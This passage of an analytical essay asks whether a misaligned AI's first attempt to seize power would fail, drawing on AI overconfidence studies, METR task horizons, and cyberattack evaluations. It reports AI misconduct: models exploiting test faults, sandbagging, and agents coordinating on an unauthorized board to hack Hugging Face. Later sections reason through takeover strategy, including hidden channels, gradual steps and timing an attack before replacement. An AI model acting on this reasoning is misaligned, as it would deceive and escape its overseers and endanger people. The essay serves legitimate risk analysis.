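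The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the bad decisions came more from inflated estimates than from any failure to weigh gains against losses.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer programming tasks and re-estimated their chances after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering were no better than the others at predicting their success.

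The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are considerably older than the three in AgentTime. Claude models improved, so the newest models may be less overconfident. In the first two experiments, the researchers also prevented the models from reasoning before they gave an estimate, because the models could have solved the whole task that way. If a benchmark's tests wrongly reject some correct answers, a model can look more overconfident than it is.

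Barkan and colleagues think overconfidence currently limits some dangers from AI. An agent carrying out a cyberattack may reveal itself by failing, so it is more dangerous if it can tell in advance which actions will fail. An AI that wanted to hide its abilities by scoring low on a test would also need to know which questions it could answer. The researchers warn that this protection could disappear quickly if models become better at judging their own abilities.

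### Too pessimistic about time, too optimistic about success

A model can overestimate both how long a task will take and how likely it is to succeed. These errors are compatible because the time depends mainly on how fast the model works and when it stops, while success depends on whether the result is correct. GPT-4o, which appears in both Garikaparthi's study and Barkan and colleagues' study, made both errors, though on different tasks.

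A person who underestimates how long a thesis will take usually keeps working until it is good enough, so the thesis is finished late. An AI agent often stops when it judges the task complete, so if it overlooks a problem, it may finish early with a wrong answer. Suppose it expects to spend 15 minutes on a program and stops after six without noticing a fault. It has overestimated both the time it would spend and its chance of success, and it might have needed the other nine minutes to find the fault.

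This can't explain all the failures. AgentTime asked models to work on the same task for different lengths of time, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. The extra time improved the score on only about a quarter of the tasks, though it sometimes made a large difference. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

An AI that overestimates how long its preparations will take may abandon a workable plan or begin too soon. An AI that overestimates its chance of success may act when it should wait. Pessimism about time therefore does not reliably cancel out overconfidence about success.

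### What an AI planner could avoid

An AI does not need hopeful forecasts to feel better about its work. A misaligned AI planning for itself also has no funder to mislead with a low estimate, unless it consists of many agents competing for one another's resources. It could consult the record of similar cases every time, whereas people tend to get absorbed in the details of their own plan. But the experiments on success show that models can be overconfident without any obvious human motive. For example, if developers reward answers that sound confident, training could produce an error much like motivated optimism.

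The AI would still face the optimizer's curse as long as it had to choose among plans it could not evaluate perfectly. It could apply the correction more consistently than people do, but it would have no close reference class for a bid to take control from humanity. Coups, invasions and cyberattacks each resemble such a bid in some ways, and the AI would have to judge how much to learn from each.

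An AI with unusual abilities might also reasonably doubt that the human record applied to it. If it were far more capable than any human planner, shrinking its estimates towards the human average would make it too pessimistic. Kahneman and Tversky considered a similar objection, that their method will almost never predict an exceptional result. They replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptions only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional. An AI that was sure it was an exception could be right, but its certainty wouldn't show this, because an overconfident AI would be just as sure.

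Better forecasts help an AI decide whether and when to act, but they don't make a given plan more likely to succeed. Suppose an AI will act only if its best plan has at least a 60% chance of success, and it is comparing the ten plans that each really have a 50% chance. If it trusts its uncorrected estimates, at least one plan will appear to meet the threshold 82% of the time (1 − 0.841^10). The AI will act in all of those cases and fail in half of them. If it corrects its estimates, it will see that every plan has a 50% chance and wait, which avoids those failures.

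## How AI agents do on their first attempts

An AI that forecasts well can turn down a bad plan, but it still has to carry out the plan it chooses. Researchers have measured for several years how *AI agents* perform on long tasks. These agents are language models that can use a computer and take many steps on their own. Most of these tasks involve software, and a computer can check the result.

### The 50% time horizon

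METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays engineers and security specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

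A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, though the agent usually finishes several times faster. A long task has to be a single piece of work, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One reason is that METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

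A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also adds more difficulty for AI models at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily on longer tasks. The increase from three minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than the increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

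A horizon also depends on what METR counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Sol exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the tasks prohibited, and its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. A misaligned AI might be willing to break rules, but passing a test by exploiting its faults is different from completing the task.

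METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled its November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the rest of the title that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

### From even odds to near certainty

A planner with only one chance would want better odds than a coin toss. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter a task must be for an agent to do it reliably. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of success is then

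success = 2^(−t / h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The formula is the same as the one for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The product rule would have this effect if longer tasks simply had more independent steps.

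For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the longest tasks it could do with 80% and 99% reliability would be

16 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 16 × 0.322 = 5.2 hours

16 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 16 × 0.0145 = 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. For Mythos Preview, the model predicts an 80% horizon of five hours, but press reports in May gave about three, and the technology writer Ramez Naam gives four in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

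Hamilton (2026) tried a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is less than 1, the agent's failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he writes that his original model was too optimistic about tasks shorter than an agent's 50% horizon and too pessimistic about longer ones.

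The choice of curve matters a great deal far from the 50% point. This table shows results from three curves for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. The second is the type METR uses, set so that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 0.1% |
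| METR's type of curve | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 9% |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 6% |

The data can't show which curve is right. Hamilton's formula fitted better for seven models and METR's type of curve for another seven. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort it. An agent's 50% horizon isn't enough to determine whether it would almost certainly complete a one-hour job.

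A failure rate that falls during a task may mean that agents correct some of their early mistakes. But the overall rate could also fall if each task had a constant failure rate and some tasks were harder than others of the same length. The agent would fail most of the hard tasks early, leaving mostly easier ones. The same kind of selection may explain the falling risk for fighter pilots. Ord points out that the human figures could have a similar explanation, because they combine people of different ability.

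OpenAI's records of its own research work also show success falling more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate would imply. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Under a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so the second figure would be about 21%. This is only a rough check, because the two groups may contain different kinds of work.

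### One try against many

If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An agent with a 50% chance on each attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts.

In practice, repeated attempts by the same model are often far from independent. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when its estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on each of the mixed tasks was 50%, its overall chance on one try was

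1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 50%

and its chance of succeeding at least once in six tries was

1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^6) = 66%

That is far below 98%, because retrying helps only when the first failure was partly bad luck. If the agent lacks an ability or a fact the task requires, more copies of it will probably fail too.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly tested whether agents can carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on such simulations. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI reports that a later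 version succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

If the 32 steps are independent, raising the success rate of each from about 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the overall success rate from 30% to 60%. But ten attempts are too few to measure either overall rate well. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%, so luck could explain the difference. The later version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that network before, so this is better evidence of progress.

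These networks were small, and the agents started with access to them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. The results are therefore more comparable to the record of rocket launches than to that of military operations, because nobody was trying to make the attack fail.

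A failed run in the laboratory also doesn't make the next one harder, whereas a failed attack may alert the target. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance on each try, and each failure has an even chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker keeps trying until it succeeds or the defenders stop it, its chance of eventual success is

0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%

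With no risk of detection, success would be almost certain after enough tries. If the first failure always alerted the defenders, the chance of success would stay at 30%. The chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts is therefore a poor guide to an operation that allows only one.

Some tests measure how often a model succeeds on every attempt, which is closer to what a planner with one chance needs to know. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its average single-attempt score could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

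### Quick checks and slow judgments

Agents can do very large jobs if they can find and correct their mistakes with little effort. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes translating it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, largely with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes him as saying that Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and that a small team would have needed a full year to do the rewrite. It probably took well under two months, judging by Willison's (2026) joke that Sumner spent less time on the rewrite than on promising an account of it, from 9 May to 8 July.

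The rewrite suited an AI agent because the old program defined what the new one should do. A compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, could also find many errors within seconds, and bad code was easy to replace. Sumner spent about three hours discussing the job with Claude before writing any code, then used trial runs and had the results reviewed for faults. The final program came from many small attempts, much like a staged release. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. We also can't infer how often such projects fail from a single success that he chose to write about.

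Agents have done much worse on work with no quick way to check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate funds for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors scored the agents' papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

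The agents proposed ideas similar to the original authors' ideas, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with time left and more than half of their model budget unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach.

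Like the planners of the Bay of Pigs, the agents had important warnings and didn't use them well. Overconfidence, which other experiments have found in AI models, doesn't fully explain this, because the papers didn't meet the agents' own standard for success. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work.

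METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and maths, where a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check METR's older tasks, so they resemble the training more than most real work does.

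Real work at AI companies falls between these extremes. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved starting it and 25% of those that involved writing the code to run finished models. But they are improving quickly. Their estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours was only 23% in March 2026 and had doubled by October.

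Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Much of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to each project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might work up to ten times faster, which would reduce the four hours to as little as 24 minutes, much closer to the company figures. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes his adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and the companies were using different models.

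### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a message board OpenAI had not authorized. About 1,200 agents used the board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

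The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July, so its staff had noticed within three days of the attack's end. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covers OpenAI's report and the outside investigation.

The incident shows that agents can get into a real organization's systems before anyone stops them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. Because the agents weren't seeking power, the attack is weak evidence of how well agents would hide or sustain an attempt to take control. The time it took to notice the break-in is also a biased measure, because people can calculate the delay only for break-ins they eventually discover.

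## Would a misaligned AI face the same odds?

Early flights of modified rockets fail about one time in ten, first flights of new designs about one time in two, and drugs entering human trials about nine times in ten. A misaligned AI's first bid for power could fail at a rate anywhere in that range or outside it, because the rate depends on who is planning, what they can practise and who is trying to stop them. Past failure rates alone can't settle the question, which depends more on the argument's other three premises: that reasoning doesn't remove the causes of failure, that the AI couldn't rehearse without exposing itself, and that people would notice the failure and respond in time.

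### Causes an AI might avoid, share or add

An AI would not be equally exposed to all the causes of past failures, and it might add some of its own.

| Cause of failure | Example | Would it affect an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| One part of the force lacks what another part knows | The dust hazard that nobody mentioned to the Eagle Claw pilots | Less, if its copies can communicate freely |
| Fatigue and fear | Soldiers in a long battle | Only through human helpers |
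| Rivalry and divided command | The officer at Queenston who refused to take part | Less, if its copies share a goal |
| Missing facts | The empty camp at Son Tay | Yes |
| The other side's choices | Ukraine's resistance in 2022 | Yes |
| Accidents that compound | Motor trouble and runaway freighters at the Bay of Pigs | Yes, though spare capacity helps |
| Errors shared by every copy | The two identical guidance units on Ariane 5 | Yes, probably more than a human team |
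| Dependence on machinery the other side controls | No close historical example | Yes |

The AI's advantages in the first three rows are uncertain. The Eagle Claw planners restricted information to keep the operation secret, and an AI might have to do the same, since any copy that knew the plan could reveal it. Its copies would also need a communication channel that their developers didn't monitor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found an unauthorized message board, but investigators later examined how they had used it. Carlsmith points out that copies of one model can also have conflicting aims, for instance if each cares about what happens to itself.

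An AI might be better than people at collecting missing facts, because many of them are now on computers that a skilled hacker can reach. It couldn't find out about decisions that nobody had made yet, but it might be able to read the guards' messages in a case like Son Tay, where the planners studied photographs of weeds to judge whether anyone was in the camp.

Shared errors would make it harder for an AI to check its own plan. If ten reviewers each had an 80% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about once in ten million times (0.2^10). If they were copies that always missed the same flaws, all ten would miss it one time in five. Human reviewers also share assumptions, as they did when they approved the Bay of Pigs plan, so the real difference between human and AI reviewers would be smaller.

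An AI also runs on machines that people own, power and repair. titotal argues that this favours people, who can live and fight without computers or electricity. Critics reply that modern society needs electricity too, and that a long blackout might kill more than a tenth of the population. People might therefore hesitate to switch everything off, especially if they weren't sure how serious the attack was.

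A sum with invented inputs shows how these differences could change the odds. Suppose human planners fail in half of their first attempts at some kind of operation, and better use of the facts they already had would have prevented 60% of those failures. A planner that never made such mistakes would fail 20% of the time. If shared errors and dependence on human machinery add an independent 15% risk, the AI fails

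1 − 0.80 × 0.85 = 32%

of the time. The 60% may be too generous, because removing one cause doesn't always save an operation. Task Force Smith would probably have lost even if someone had tested its old rockets.

### One large stroke or many small steps

Carlsmith explains the Moon landing by saying that people first worked on lower-stakes problems that were close enough to the real one. A misaligned AI could get some of this practice with its developers' approval. Researchers already ask agents to break into practice networks, and an AI in an ordinary job might negotiate with suppliers, manage projects and persuade customers. The AI would have to hide its purpose, but unlike the Son Tay raiders, it would not have to hide the practice itself.

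An AI could not so easily rehearse how people would react to a real attack. AI developers have a similar problem, because they can test an AI's behaviour only before it is able to take over, and an AI that recognizes a real opportunity may behave differently than it did in tests.

Some alignment researchers reply that a change of setting doesn't always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That is reasonable, but anyone who trusts lower-stakes tests to make an AI safe should allow that lower-stakes practice might also prepare an AI for a takeover. The main difference is that developers can test openly and discuss the results.

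An AI might also never make a single, decisive attempt to take power. It could gain money, computer access and influence over officials through many ordinary steps, retrying those that failed. Each failure might look like a software fault or a rejected proposal. The failure rate of raids would then be a poor guide to the AI's odds, because most raiders can't withdraw after a bad start and try again.

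But taking many steps also gives people many chances to discover the plan. If each of 200 steps has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the AI has only a 13% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.99^200). If the chance is 0.1% per step, the AI has an 82% chance. So the gradual route is attractive to the AI only if the steps look very innocent or people ignore what they find.

Timing matters too if several AIs seek power separately. Carlsmith notes that if two act six months apart, people may have fully recovered from the first incident before the second begins, but they would have less chance to recover if the gap were only a few days. AIs that weren't working together might still act at about the same time, for instance because a war had made everyone more vulnerable, or because one AI's attempt prompted the others to join in.

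At some point in a gradual takeover, the AI would probably have to do something that people would resist if they could. By then, it might be like a coup plotter who already commands the army and may not have to fight at all.

### The conquistadors

A few conquerors have succeeded with tiny forces and very poor information. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) argues from three of them that an AI might take over without overwhelming resources or vastly better technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an empire of several million people that he knew mainly from rumours. Two years later he controlled its capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about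 a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says the conquistadors were nearly wiped out several times. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled Tenochtitlan through him, but in the summer of 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards. They fought their way out overnight with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city already close to rebelling against the Aztecs. In May 1521 Cortés attacked again with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so at least 98% of his army was local.

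Cortés's first attempt to hold the capital failed publicly, and the Aztecs then had most of a year to respond. But many neighbouring cities sided with Cortés, some tried to stay neutral, and smallpox killed people on every side. His story supports the claim that first attempts often go wrong, but it is evidence against the claim that a failed attempt saves the defenders.

Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies who help win the next. He thinks an AI might similarly advise one human faction against another and gradually become the real ruler. Cortés's plan didn't have to be perfect or secret, because his enemies couldn't finish him off after he failed. An AI whose developers could shut it down would not have that protection unless it had already copied itself elsewhere or found powerful supporters.

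None of these three cases shows a small force conquering a whole empire that was free of epidemics, which limits their value as precedents. Critics told Kokotajlo that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success in the Americas. He added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. He points out that plague and civil war played no part in Afonso's success, but Afonso only wanted ports.

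The conquerors also had relevant experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts along the African coast for about a century. Pizarro's strategy resembled Cortés's, and Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro had learned from it. No AI would have experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give it a similar advantage, but the conquests are not evidence of this, because he attributes the conquistadors' greater cunning to their experience.

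Three famous winners are a poor sample. Kokotajlo replies that he didn't cherry-pick them, because the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas and there was no second Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to fail in. Before looking for a third case, he also predicted that one would exist. Asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to 12 other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved or otherwise died. With two successes in the Americas, that would be a success rate of 14% to 25%. Most of those parties never found an empire to fight, so this rate hardly measures military success, but it fits his modest claim that such conquests are "occasionally possible".

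### The most impatient AI acts first

titotal's prediction that a foolish AI would attack first comes with a simulation. A thousand misaligned AIs secretly prepare to take over. They all actually need ten years of preparation to have an 80% chance of victory, but each has to guess how long it needs. The guesses average ten years and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two. Each AI attacks when its own guess runs out, so the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest guess. In titotal's runs, this most often happened after about 3.8 years.

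The result follows from the way the lowest of many guesses behaves, much as the optimizer's curse follows from the highest. With a thousand independent guesses, the lowest is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the middle:

10 − 3.24 × 2 = 3.5 years

titotal's model gives a date but not a chance of success. The last column of this table adds the illustrative assumption that an AI's chance doubles with each year of preparation and reaches 80% in year ten.

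| Independent AIs | Average date of first attack | Chance that nobody attacks before year ten | Chance of success for an attack at the average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 years | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% | 25% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | practically zero | 1% |

With only three AIs, the first attack is much less premature and isn't certain to fail, so the comforting result depends partly on many AIs plotting independently.

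titotal also tried releasing the AIs over five years. The preparation they needed fell from ten years to one as the models improved, and their guesses became more accurate. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early.

In one version, titotal spread the releases over 50 years and had the required preparation time fall from 100 years to one. The early AIs were overconfident, but even their underestimates were so long that accurate later models acted first. When titotal cut the starting requirement to 70 years, the first attack was premature again. A well-prepared AI acts first only if abilities improve quickly and the early errors aren't too large. titotal thinks these conditions are possible but unlikely.

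A serious objection is that copies of one model would probably make similar guesses. Suppose 90% of the variance in the thousand guesses comes from an error they all share. The average first attack then comes after

10 − 2 × √0.1 × 3.24 = 8.0 years

and there is about a 14% chance that nobody attacks early. In both respects, the thousand AIs behave roughly like three independent ones. titotal counts separate versions as different AIs, which helps, but successive versions from one company may still share training data and mistakes.

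A shared error could also make many AIs attack too early at about the same time. That would be a more conspicuous failure than one AI acting alone, but the attack would be harder to defeat. Even if the AIs don't share an error, titotal expects one attack to trigger others, because the remaining plotters would know a crackdown was coming.

Another objection is that an AI might wait until it was almost certain to win, but titotal doubts that every AI would be so patient. Even an AI that judges its odds accurately can have good reason to make an attempt that will probably fail. For example, an AI that cares only about taking over might have a 10% chance of success now and an 80% chance in two years if it hasn't been replaced. If there is a 40% chance each year that developers will replace it, waiting gives it a 0.6² × 0.8 ≈ 29% chance of success, so it should wait. If the yearly chance of replacement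 is 70%, waiting gives it only a 7% chance, so it should attack now. An AI that expected its successor to share its goals would lose less by being replaced, so it would have more reason to wait.

Critics also doubt that many AIs are both capable enough to plan a takeover and foolish enough to misjudge it badly. Language models learn from much writing about AI takeovers, including arguments about why an early attempt would fail. That might make a model cautious, but the history of invasions and coups shows that people can read about overconfidence and still be overconfident.

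### An AI that waits until it would win

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not make the clumsy mistakes of weaker systems. If it judged its chances accurately and acted only when they were at least 95%, its first attempt would have at most a 5% chance of failing. The failure rates of ordinary operations would then be irrelevant, because the AI would have rejected the kinds of plan that produced them.

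They also doubt that people could easily see the danger growing. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, they write, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human-like didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. AIs might never do anything unmistakably alarming while they are still weak enough to be safe.

Some critics reply that developers don't jump straight from harmless systems to unbeatable ones. If abilities grow gradually, some AI will have a 10% chance of taking over before another has a 95% chance, and one of the weaker AIs may try. Other critics argue that an AI with bad intentions would have to hide them perfectly through several generations of models, while still making mistakes at most other tasks. They expect several failures of increasing size.

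Those failures might not lead to a solution. Developers could retrain a misbehaving model until the problem was rare enough to tolerate, then build a more capable one whose flaws were harder to detect. People would have wasted many chances to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies already behave this way, and contrast them with aviation investigators, who examine each crash in such detail that fatal accidents happen less than once in 20 million flight hours.

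The two sides mainly disagree about the period in between, when an AI might want to take over but would probably lose. If this period lasts for years and includes many different AIs, the early failure titotal describes is quite likely. If it lasts only weeks, or the AIs are patient, the first serious attempt may succeed. Neither side can yet show which is more likely, because nobody has observed an AI in that position.

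### Failure, notice and response

A failed bid is a useful warning only if people notice it and respond well. Suppose the first bid has an 80% chance of failing, people have a 70% chance of recognizing a failed bid for what it was, and they then have a 60% chance of responding effectively. The chance of a useful warning is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.34

or about one in three. The AI wins 20% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, it fails but people miss the warning or waste it. All three inputs are illustrative, but the calculation shows why someone can confidently expect a first bid to fail and still not rely on being warned.

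The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that people may notice an attack within days, but a quiet theft of computing power could take much longer to find. Even then, someone who finds a damaged network may blame a criminal gang, a foreign government or an ordinary fault rather than an AI.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions a warning must meet to lead to effective action. The event must be likely enough to happen, and early enough for people to react. It must also be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must attribute it to AI, turn against further AI development as a result, and have a workable policy available. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold 43% of the time (0.9^8), and at 80% each, 17% of the time. The conditions probably aren't independent, since a very vivid event is also likely to be surprising, so the true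 chance could be higher.

The article uses past cyberattacks to show that the public may respond more to disruption than to technical sophistication. In 2015 attackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals held the Colonial Pipeline's billing systems to ransom, and the company responded by shutting down the pipeline. The queues and panic buying at petrol stations in the south-eastern United States got far more attention than the Ukrainian attack, although the criminals never touched the pipeline's controls.

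The article leaves the case of an AI acting on its own for future work. A failed attempt by such an AI would in some ways be a better warning than the article's main example, a pandemic that somebody created with AI's help. Investigators may never learn where a virus came from, whereas an AI's developer may have records of what it did. A failed attempt by an AI would also be harder to blame on bad people using a good tool. But the developer might claim that a more intelligent AI, or a better AI guard, would prevent another attempt. People might also get used to a series of small incidents, none of them bad enough to change policy.

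Yudkowsky and Soares say AIs have already lied, attempted blackmail and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that most people paid little attention. titotal expects a much stronger reaction if an AI kills people, but that means a warning might have to be deadly to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a fairly small disaster could have a large effect if people had prepared for it. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Iraq had not carried out. Some officials already wanted to remove Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

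Without a good response, even poor attempts become dangerous when there are enough of them. If seven AIs each make an independent bid with a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9^7 = 52%

This is so even though each bid, including the first, has a 90% chance of failing.

The calculation assumes that nobody learns between attempts. If defenders learned enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chance of success, at least one of the seven would succeed about 19% of the time. If later AIs were more capable and their chances rose from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40%, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of the first four would succeed.

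People might also prevent later attempts. With the same 70% chance of recognizing a failed bid and 60% chance of responding effectively, each failure has a 42% chance of ending the series. If each bid has a 10% chance of success, the chance that one of up to seven succeeds then falls from 52% to about 21%. An early failure would therefore be valuable mainly because it might lead people to stop the next attempt, and whether they did would depend partly on what they had prepared beforehand.
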